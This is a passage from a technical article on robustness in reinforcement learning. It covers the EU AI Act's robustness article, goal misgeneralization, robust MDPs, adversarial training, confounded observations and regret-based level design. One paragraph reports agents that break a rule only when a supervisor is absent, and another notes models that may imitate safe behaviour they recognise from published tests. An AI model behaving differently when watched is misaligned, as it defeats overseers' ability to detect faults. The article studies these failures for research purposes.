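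The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. A learned controller for an industrial machine could fall under the article, while an agent that only plays Atari games would not.

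Article 15 does not define robustness or mention an agent's goals. It is unclear whether a system that competently pursued the wrong target when a coin was in an unusual place would breach the rule, since the coin's position is neither a fault nor an attack. The article comes closer to addressing policy confounding, in which an agent's habits shape what it learns from, in its rule for systems that keep learning after release. Developers of these systems must reduce the risk of a similar loop, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

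The article does not set a test of robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

### What the word covers

"Robust" can mean that an agent keeps its skill, that it keeps pursuing the intended goal, or that it withstands an attacker. An agent may do one of these and fail at another. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but did not pursue the intended goal, and KataGo had superhuman skill but could not withstand an attacker.

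The first name for the CoinRun failure was "objective robustness failure", meaning that the agent kept its skill after the change but not its objective. Langosco and colleagues later replaced this with "goal misgeneralization", a term they took from Shah and colleagues. The new name makes it harder to confuse the failure with a loss of skill.

Technical papers often use a narrower definition. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) calls a policy robust if it maximises reward while allowing for a bad, or even adversarial, model of the environment. In one version, an adversary replaces the agent's chosen action with some fixed probability. In another, the adversary adds a disturbance to the action, like a sudden push on a robot. The resulting policies also performed better without disturbances.

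A CoinRun agent trained this way, with the coin always at the end of the level, would learn to recover from disturbed jumps but still wouldn't need to look for the coin. It could fully meet this definition of robustness while keeping its shortcut of heading for the end of the level.

### When greater competence does harm

Making such an agent more skilful could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the agent has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues similarly suggest that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

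Whether more skill does harm depends on the task. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal acts competently in new conditions with probability $q$. If it reaches the wrong goal it does harm $H$, and if it fails through incompetence it does harm $c$. The expected harm is

$$qH + (1-q)c$$

so greater competence makes things worse only if $H$ is larger than $c$. In CoinRun the two are about equal, because the agent misses the coin whether it runs to the wall or falls into a pit. In the task with coloured spheres, the agent that skilfully followed a misleading partner scored far below random play, so there $H$ was larger. Incompetence can also be the costlier failure, and the trading systems in the Flash Crash did enormous damage without skilfully pursuing anything.

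One reply to the objection is that researchers should measure robustness by the true goal. A CoinRun agent would then get credit for collecting the coin, not for reaching the wall. The performance function of Leike and colleagues works this way, but they could write it down because they had designed the environments. They note that in real applications the true function is only implicit in the behaviour the designer wants, and even the designer cannot access it directly.

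Scoring by the true goal can still favour the wrong agent if few test levels separate the two goals. Suppose the coin is at the far right in 90 of 100 test levels and elsewhere in the other ten. One agent heads for the far right regardless of the coin and survives 95% of levels, while another seeks the coin and survives 80%. Leaving aside coins hit by accident, the first collects 85.5 coins on average and the second collects 80, so the agent with the wrong goal scores higher. Its fault shows up only when the ten levels with a moved coin are scored separately, because there it collects none and the other agent collects eight on average.

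### When the test becomes the target

Developers can start training for a robustness test once it is published. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They apply it to the goals people set for AI systems, but it also applies to robustness tests. They also caution against concentrating on one simplified problem, in which an attacker may change an image only imperceptibly. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the picture, and malware can evade a detector without resembling harmless software.

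Training KataGo on known ring attacks, for example, did not protect it from new ones. Selection alone can also inflate a score. If a team tests 100 equally robust agents, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of two points, the best score will be about five points too high on average.

A published test may also have appeared in a language model's training text. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the environments of Leike and colleagues, which had been public since 2017. The researchers wanted the models to explore the environments as if they were new, because a model that recognised one might imitate the safe behaviour it had read about.

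Amodei and colleagues recommend testing a system on distributions substantially different from any it trained on. New conditions may not be enough if the agent can detect that it is being tested. In another environment from Leike and colleagues, crossing a certain square shortens the route, but the agent loses 30 points for it if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes. The designers wanted the agent to avoid the square in every episode. Both Rainbow and A2C learned to cross it only when the supervisor was absent, so a test with the supervisor present would not have revealed the problem.

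## Does training for the worst case remove shortcuts?

A developer can test a finished agent for robustness or build robustness into the training objective. Robust objectives give rare and difficult situations more influence than average return does, but they do this in different ways and can favour very different policies.

### Average, worst case and regret

Let $\theta$ stand for a situation that the agent might meet, such as one maze layout, and let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in that situation. If situation $\theta$ arises with probability $p(\theta)$, the first two objectives are

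$$\text{expected return} = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,J_\theta(\pi), \qquad \text{worst-case return} = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} J_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the uncertainty set, the set of situations in which the policy has to perform. The third objective uses regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve in a situation and the return that this policy obtains there:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi)$$

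Under minimax regret, the best policy is the one whose largest regret over $\Theta$ is smallest.

Suppose an agent can face three situations. In A, which makes up 98% of training, a spurious cue predicts the right action. In B, the cue fails. In C, no policy can do well, such as on a road so icy that every car must drive slowly. A shortcut policy relies on the cue, an intended policy ignores it, and a timid policy does almost nothing in all three situations.

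| Policy | A (98%) | B (1%) | C (1%) | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | | | |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.981** | 0 | 1 |
| Intended | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.05 | **0.05** |
| Timid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.9 |

Each objective favors a different policy. The shortcut policy has the highest expected return because it gains slightly in A and fails only in B. If B made up more than about 3% of training, the intended policy would have a higher expected return. The timid policy has the best worst-case return because it earns 0.1 in C, where the intended policy earns 0.05. Its poor results in A and B don't matter because worst-case return depends only on each policy's lowest return. Regret accounts for this by comparing each return with what was possible. Almost nothing was possible in C, so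 a low return there adds little regret.

The ranking also depends on which situations are in the set. Without C, the intended policy has the best worst case by a wide margin, 0.95. Without B, the shortcut policy has no regret and ties with the timid policy for the best worst case. So none of the three objectives penalizes a shortcut unless the set includes a situation in which its cue fails.

Regret also has a practical difficulty, because developers rarely know the best achievable return in each situation and have to estimate it.

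### The robust Markov decision process

The standard formal version of worst-case training is the robust Markov decision process, which *ADARL* (2025) credits to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, but the probabilities of moving from one state to another are known only to lie within an uncertainty set. A policy's score is its return under the worst probabilities in that set.

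The set usually contains everything within a distance $\sigma$ of the probabilities seen in training. If $P^0_{s,a}$ gives the training probabilities of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a} = \{P_{s,a} : \rho(P_{s,a}, P^0_{s,a}) \le \sigma\}$$

where $\rho$ measures distance. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1.

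Most work also assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst-case choice for one pair of state and action places no limit on the choice for any other pair. Under this assumption, the best worst-case return can be calculated backwards from the end of the episode, one step at a time, with a Bellman equation:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \min_{P \in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

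An ordinary Bellman equation has the same form without the minimum.

The rectangularity assumption makes the problem tractable but adds pessimism. For example, the wind on a drone's route might blow steadily from the left or steadily from the right all day. A rectangular set cannot represent a single cause that affects many states together, so it also allows the wind to change direction at every point of the route, always to whichever side does more harm.

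The pessimism builds up over time. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a good state, which it always does in training, and nothing after falling into a bad one. With total variation and $\sigma = 0.1$, the worst case moves 10% of the probability to the bad state at each step. The policy's value falls from 10 to about 6.5 over 10 steps, and from 100 to about 10 over 100 steps.

Planning for the worst case works as intended when the set does contain the danger. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares a robust planner with an ordinary one on three small models. Under worst-case probabilities, the ordinary planner's policies had long-run average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the robust planner reached the best possible values of 0, −0.075 and 0.4. In two of the models, the ordinary planner always chose the riskier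 policy because its outcomes looked favourable under the training probabilities.

### Training against disturbing forces

Such calculations are impractical for a simulated robot with a neural network as its policy. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the minimum with a second learner. Their method, known as RARL, trains an adversary that pushes on the robot, for example on its feet, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. If $\mu$ is the robot's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, the objective is

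$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^\mu_t, a^\nu_t)\Big]$$

The robot's policy improves for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary improves against the fixed policy, and the two phases repeat. The limit on the adversary's force controls how pessimistic the training is. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and if the limit is too high, the robot can never succeed.

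Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, with 50 policies per task, against a baseline trained with TRPO, an algorithm closely related to PPO. RARL policies performed better when an adversary pushed the robot, and also when the robot's mass or the ground's friction changed, although training had varied neither. Even without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher than the best baseline on the two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418) and the running half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093). On the other three tasks, their scores were within about 1% of each other.

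The method assumes that a mismatch between training and test acts like an extra force. This is reasonable for differences in friction and mass, but pushing the agent during training does not remove a false cue. Disturbing the agent's jumps in CoinRun would also leave the false cue in place.

An adversary's forces might still help against shortcuts that come from an agent's own habits. In the T-Maze, an adversary that could push the agent onto the other path during training would penalize forgetting the signal, much as random actions did for PPO. Pinto and colleagues did not test for such habits.

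Later papers report weaknesses in the method. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found that training with a single adversary protected mostly against simple noise in the robot's actions. Training against a group of adversaries, the method it proposes, protected better against a newly trained attacker. KataGo's repeated losses to new attackers also suggest that adversarial training can fail against attackers the agent has not faced.

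*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that RARL has no formal guarantee, and that robust walkers adopt gaits with a lower centre of gravity. A low gait helps against almost any push, and the robot can adopt it without using any new information. The robot has gained a safety margin, like the agent in the lava world that keeps to a fixed path far from the edge.

### Training against altered observations

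Another group of methods leaves the environment alone and changes what the agent sees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a formal basis. When the true state is $s$, the adversary may show the agent any state in a set $B(s)$ of near neighbours, such as all readings within the error of a sensor. The agent acts on what it sees, but the environment responds to the true state. For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies

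$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that never randomises is at least as good as any other in every state. This may not hold when an adversary can falsify the agent's observations. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the adversary can make the ordinary best policy choose wrongly every time, so it earns nothing. A policy that acts at random earns something, because false observations cannot mislead it. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, since doing better in one can mean doing worse in another.

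Their remedy is a penalty on any change in the agent's action probabilities when its observation changes slightly. They justify it with a bound: the return lost to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest such change, measured by total variation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constant was wrong and proved a version that uses the average change instead of the largest:

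$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the agent's behaviour under the strongest attack and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With the common discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Two returns cannot differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when the average change in action probabilities is below 1%. The bound explains why the penalty should help but guarantees very little in practice.

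The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained some PPO agents normally, some with attacks on half of the training steps, and some with the penalty. The table gives each agent's average reward without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Normal PPO | Attacked in training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
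| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Agents attacked during training barely learned to move. The penalty improved scores under attack on all three robots and also raised scores without attacks.

In Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduced a normal DQN agent's score from 21 to −21. An agent trained with the penalty scored 21 with and without the attack.

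That Pong agent could still depend on the opponent's paddle. Changing pixel values by 1/255 leaves the paddle at about the same height as the ball, so nothing in the training or the attack separates the two cues. An agent can therefore be perfectly robust on this test and still fail completely against the lazy opponent. Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### When two observations share a hidden cause

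*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies shortcuts directly. Its example is a self-driving car that trains on busy roads by day and empty roads at night. Brightness and traffic go together because both depend on things the car does not observe, the sun and people's daily routines, not because one causes the other. A common cause of this kind is called a confounder. The car may learn to drive as if darkness meant an empty road, then fail on a night when a special event fills the streets.

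Letting the agent act for itself exposed the false cues in the imitation experiments of de Haan and colleagues, but it does not solve this problem. A car that can choose its speed still cannot darken the sky at noon to see whether the traffic changes. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses a different problem, in which a hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results in data that someone else collected.

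A set that allows every small change to the training distribution does not include a reversal of the pattern behind a shortcut. Suppose half of the training scenes are bright and busy and the other half are dark and quiet. If the pattern reverses, every scene is either bright and quiet or dark and busy. The two distributions have no scenes in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. A set wide enough to include the reversal therefore includes every other distribution, even one in which every drive begins in a pile-up. A radius of 0.1 would allow 10% of scenes to be dark and busy, but it would also allow 10% to be pile-ups. Since pile-ups are worse, they would make up the whole 10% in the worst case, and the agent would still learn nothing about dark, busy scenes.

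Ding and colleagues therefore place the uncertainty in the hidden cause. In their state-confounded Markov decision process, each component $i$ of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden variable $c$:

$$s^i_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}^i(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad c_t \sim P^c$$

In the robust version, only the distribution $P^c$ may vary, within a distance $\sigma$ of the one in training. The Bellman equation then takes its minimum over the hidden cause instead of the next state:

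$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{P \in\, \mathcal{U}(P^c)} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\Big[\sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a,c)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

If $c$ is whether a special event is taking place, the set now includes busy roads at night without including every imaginable disaster.

### What the theorem proves

Their main theorem compares the two kinds of robust policy in episodes of $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a hidden variable with two values, and a radius for the hidden cause above one half. For some such problems, the worst-case return of the policy that is robust to the hidden cause is at least $T/8$ higher than the standard robust policy's, whatever radius the standard method uses.

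The proof uses a small constructed problem. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the first step, and its first action determines where it stays for the rest of the episode. In training, $c$ is always 0, and action 0 leads to a place with a reward of 1 per step while action 1 leads to a place with no reward. When $c$ is 1, the results of the two actions are reversed.

The standard method's worst case reduces the value of both actions by the same proportion, so action 0 still looks better at any radius below 1, and the two tie at a radius of 1. If $c = 1$ throughout the test and $T = 9$, the agent collects a total reward of 1. The policy that is robust to the hidden cause picks each action with probability 1/2 and collects 5 on average.

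In the coin-toss example, the agent cannot observe $c$ before it acts, so it has no better cue to learn, and the winning policy only hedges. That policy also averages 5 in training, where always choosing action 0 would earn 9. The theorem therefore proves that the standard set can miss an important shift, but not that the new objective teaches an agent the intended rule.

### How RSC-SAC works

A developer doesn't normally know the hidden cause or how it affects each part of the state, so Ding and colleagues approximate the effect of changing it. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, alters part of the experience that SAC learns from:

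1. The agent acts as usual and stores each state, action, reward and next state in the buffer.
2. From each batch of stored experience, the algorithm randomly selects a share $\beta$ of the samples to alter.
3. In each selected state, it picks one component at random, such as brightness, and replaces its value with the value from another sample in the batch. It chooses the sample $k$ that differs most in that component and least in all the others:

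$$k = \arg\max_k \frac{(s^i - s^i_k)^2}{\lVert s^{\neg i} - s^{\neg i}_k \rVert^2}$$

4. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state that would follow from the altered state. The model includes a causal graph, a table of which inputs affect which outputs, and a penalty on the number of links pushes it to drop inputs that it does not need.
5. SAC trains on the mixture of real and altered experience.

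For example, a state might have brightness 1 and traffic 0.9, while one other sample in the batch has brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8, and another has brightness 0 and traffic 0.1. The formula gives the first of these other samples a score of 1 (0.01/0.01) and the second a score of about 1.6 (1/0.64). The algorithm therefore copies the second sample's brightness and produces a dark scene with heavy traffic, a combination that never appeared in training.

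The algorithm picks a component to alter at random and gives it a new value without regard to return, then maximises average return on the mixture. So despite the theory behind it, the algorithm does not search for the worst hidden cause. In the earlier example, this amounts to adding situation B to training until the shortcut no longer raises average return. The improvements below are therefore evidence that breaking correlations in the training data helps, but they provide little evidence on whether minimising over a set helps further.

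Swapping values can also break real relations between parts of the state. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance.

### Results on eight tasks

Ding and colleagues found no existing benchmark for false correlations within the state, so they built one with four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The test reverses the correlation that held in training. The table gives scores after this reversal, scaled so that 1 is plain SAC's score under training conditions. The noise-trained agents learned from states with Gaussian noise added. ATLA, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that alters the agent's observations.

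| Task | Pattern in training | SAC | Noise-trained | ATLA | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy roads by day, empty roads at night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | The other car always speeds up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
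| Lift | The cube's colour matches its side of the table | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack | The cube and plate are on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | The direction of the dirt matches the side of a cube | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | The handle is low when the door is near | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score on every task. It also scored at least 0.92 on each task under training conditions, so the reversed versions were not simply too hard, and the other agents' losses fit the definition of a shortcut well.

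The two standard robust methods did no better than plain SAC on average, and they did clearly worse on Crossing. The noise-trained agent scored low there partly because it drove worse in general, scoring only 0.78 even under training conditions. But it also lost about 40% of that score after the shift, compared with 19% for SAC.

However, noise training only roughly approximates solving a robust Markov decision process, because it adds random changes to the state instead of searching for the worst one. Of the methods in the table, only ATLA trains against an adversary, which makes small changes to what the agent sees. Solving the robust problem exactly might give different results, although, based on the argument about total variation, the usual uncertainty sets would probably still not contain the reversal.

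Both the causal graph and the swapping of values contribute to RSC-SAC's advantage. On Behavior, its score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the graph and to 0.66 without the swapping. A simpler method, SAC with a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer inputs, helped when the false cue was irrelevant to the task, as colour is in Lift, but not when both parts of the pattern mattered, as the positions of the cube and plate do in Stack. An agent cannot solve Stack by ignoring an input, because it has to learn that the two positions vary independently.

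RSC-SAC was not robust to strong random noise in Lift, where it scored 0.44, about the same as plain SAC (0.46) and below an agent trained on weaker noise (0.51).

The method's main limitation is that it relies on states whose components are meaningful on their own. Ding and colleagues evaluated it only on low-dimensional states of 12 to 110 numbers, in which quantities such as brightness had their own components. Replacing one of those numbers produces a meaningful new scene, but replacing one pixel in a picture of a road does not. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models could extend the method to images. It might suit the Pong agents that work from a list of objects, since replacing the height of the opponent's paddle would separate it from the height of the ball, without the developer needing to know in advance that the paddle was the problem.

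The tasks were also designed with the method's assumptions in mind. Real tasks may have false cues that span many components, and changing one component at a time could leave those cues intact.

### Representations meant to ignore irrelevant input

A network could also learn an internal representation that leaves out irrelevant details. One method in the comparison, DBC, gives two states similar representations if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. For example, two road scenes that differ only in the colour of the sky should have nearly the same representation if that colour doesn't affect what happens next.

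This works only if the training data show that the sky makes no difference. If every dark scene is quiet, the data contain no dark, busy scene to compare with a bright, busy one. Darkness also predicts fewer cars ahead, so it looks relevant by this measure. Ding and colleagues write that methods for learning invariant features usually assume access to several training environments in which the hidden cause takes different values, an assumption that is not always realistic.

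DBC averaged 0.27 over the eight shifted tasks, below plain SAC's 0.40. This is a poor test of the idea, because DBC learned some tasks badly, scoring 0.01 on Door even under training conditions. On the four driving tasks, which it learned reasonably well, it lost between 20% and 79% of its score after the shift. Plain SAC lost between 19% and 87%, so DBC gave no consistent protection.

Task scrubbing stopped some robot policies from following the camera angle, but it had an advantage that DBC lacks. The researchers gave the network the task that each demonstration belonged to, which specified what the images should not reveal.

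### The cost in ordinary performance

Robust training can lower an agent's score under ordinary conditions, but the results vary widely. Pinto and colleagues found little or no loss. Agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty often scored higher, but attacking agents during training destroyed performance on the same robots. RSC-SAC averaged about 0.98 of plain SAC's score under training conditions. It gained no robustness when 1% of its data was altered, did well in both training and changed conditions at 20% to 70%, and did badly in both above 80%.

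How much performance an agent loses by ignoring a false cue depends on whether the cue carries information that the agent cannot get elsewhere. In Pong the ball is visible, so the object-based agents lost nothing when they could no longer see the opponent's paddle. A driver approaching a blind corner cannot see whether a car is coming. On most nights darkness does mean fewer cars, so a driver who ignores it will slow down more often than necessary. In the coin-toss problem, protection against the hidden cause reduced the return in training from 9 to 5, and better training could not avoid that loss.

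Developers usually set the balance by trying several strengths of penalty and keeping the best. Andam and colleagues propose fixing the required level of robustness instead:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \ge d$$

The weight on the penalty then rises during training whenever the estimated worst-case return is below $d$, and falls once the policy meets the requirement. This makes the trade-off explicit, but $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ measures return only under small changes to the observation, so a policy could satisfy the constraint while relying entirely on a false cue.

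### A broader comparison in 2026

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on the changes it was designed for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under the same 220 altered conditions. The comparison includes versions of RARL, ATLA and the method of Ding and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *RobustRLlib*. On a normalised scale, the robust algorithms scored on average 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes became more severe.

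The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, a version of ATLA designed for altered observations also did best when changes affected the agent's actions. Some of its lead over plain PPO may come from longer training, since it trained for about 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million. When several changes occurred together, the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores.

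Most of these conditions alter physics, sensors, actions or timing, so they test general fragility more than shortcuts. In the comparison by type of change, only one task, a door-opening task, tests what happens when meaningful parts of the scene relate to each other differently.

Another result shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues trained the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring its camera images reduced performance to a third of its normal level, while changing their brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

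## Can training situations be chosen so that shortcuts stop paying?

RSC-SAC altered the agent's stored experience so that relying on false cues hurt its performance in training. When a program generates the training levels, developers can instead vary the levels at random or have a program pick out the ones the agent handles badly.

### Random variation

Domain randomization means training on situations sampled at random from a fixed, deliberately varied distribution. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network that located an object on a table from one camera image, for use by a robot arm. The network learned from labelled examples, not from reward, and all the labelled images came from a crude simulator. For each image, the simulator changed the colours and patterns of the objects, table, floor and robot,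 moved the lights and camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, and the robot could use the network to grasp objects in a cluttered scene.

Every object had a random pattern in every image, so colour carried no information about the object's position, and the network had to rely on size and shape. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states more generally that training encourages a network to ignore a property of the scene if it is independent of the right answer. Variety alone doesn't guarantee this independence. When Xing and colleagues gave their robot policies more camera views, performance got worse because each view still belonged to a single task.

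Often the variation breaks a correlation only some of the time. Suppose a cue fails in a share $q$ of the training levels, and an agent that follows it loses an average return of $L$ in those levels. If the shortcut and the intended policy do equally well everywhere else, then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\text{intended}) - J_{\text{train}}(\text{shortcut}) = qL$$

The value of $q$ stays fixed during training, however badly the agent does when the cue fails. In the cheese maze, a generator that places the cheese anywhere makes $q$ close to 1 and makes going to the corner useless. If the generator moves the cheese away from the corner in only one level in 1,000, fewer than a quarter of batches of 256 levels will contain any such level.

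### Choosing levels by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a training distribution that changes as the agent learns. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program looks for useful settings. Many versions follow a loop like this:

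1. Pick some levels, either new or stored.
2. Let the agent play them, and estimate its regret in each.
3. Keep the levels with the highest regret and discard the rest.
4. Train the agent on the levels kept, then start again.

As the agent improves on a stored level, its regret on that level falls and another level takes the level's place. Domain randomization is the special case in which every level gets the same score, so levels are chosen at random.

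If the program selected levels for low return instead of high regret, it would favour levels that no agent can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the mouse. In most runs, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes that the program stored, compared with about 18% of those from their ordinary generator. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so regret-based methods soon discard it.

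Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks. An adversary builds levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. Regret is the antagonist's best return in a level minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase regret, while the protagonist trains to reduce it. If a quick solution gets a higher return than a slow one, regret is highest in the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, so the levels get harder as the protagonist improves.

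Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on human-designed mazes. It solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. None of the mazes contained a known false cue, so these results measure general maze-solving skill. PAIRED might also miss a shortcut that both agents share. If the protagonist and the antagonist both go to the corner, the difference between their returns is zero even when the cheese is somewhere else.

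*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) had the agent return more often to levels from which it seemed likely to learn more, without using the second agent or the network that builds levels. According to *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), the chance of replaying a stored level depends on its score and on how long ago the agent last played it. The original score measured the size of the error in the agent's predictions of return. Combined with the leading method of the time, level replay improved returns on new levels of the Procgen games, a collection that includes CoinRun, by more than 76% over standard training.

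In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) turned replay into a regret-based method with a guarantee. The guarantee holds at equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing levels could do better by changing its behaviour alone. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of training uses levels chosen by regret while the rest uses random ones, the agent's worst regret at equilibrium is within $2(1-p)$ of the lowest achievable. With half of the training on random levels, this bound is 1, the full range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. The robust version therefore trains only on replayed levels and uses new random levels just to measure regret. Its agents did better on human-designed mazes and race tracks despite training on less data, which Jiang and colleagues call counterintuitive.

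Replay can only choose among levels that the generator produces. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high enough. In a maze, an edit might add a wall or move the mouse's starting point. One useful level can therefore lead to many similar ones, even if the generator rarely produces that kind.

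### Estimating regret

Since the best possible return in a level is usually unknown, Jiang and colleagues describe two substitutes for exact regret. Positive value loss compares the return in an episode with the agent's own prediction, and counts only the cases in which the agent did better than predicted. This estimate is heavily biased, because it depends on the agent's current and possibly poor policy. The other substitute uses the highest return that the agent has ever obtained in the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar formula:

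$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}_\theta(\pi) = (\text{highest return so far in } \theta) - (\text{current average return in } \theta)$$

For comparison, they also computed the exact regret. This is possible in a small maze because a standard algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese. If that path takes $d$ steps, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They used $\gamma = 0.999$, so the best return for a 20-step path is 0.981.

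The regret estimate works only if the agent sometimes does the right thing by accident. Suppose the mouse goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in this maze. Its exact regret is 0.981, but the estimate is $0 - 0 = 0$, as if the maze were unsolvable, so the program discards the level that would expose the shortcut. If the mouse had once reached the cheese by chance after 40 steps, the estimate would be about 0.96 and the program would keep the level.

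A more direct solution is to train a fresh policy to solve each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one method, FARR, does this with PPO, which takes a lot of computation when the task is slow to learn. The paper also criticises PAIRED's estimate because the antagonist can get no learning signal. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for instance in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

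### Why minimax regret rules out the shortcut

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that the program can find the worst distribution of levels for any policy. If a policy's worst regret is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then

$$\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \le \varepsilon$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those the program could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no greater than its worst regret.
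2. By assumption, its worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest worst regret that any policy achieves.
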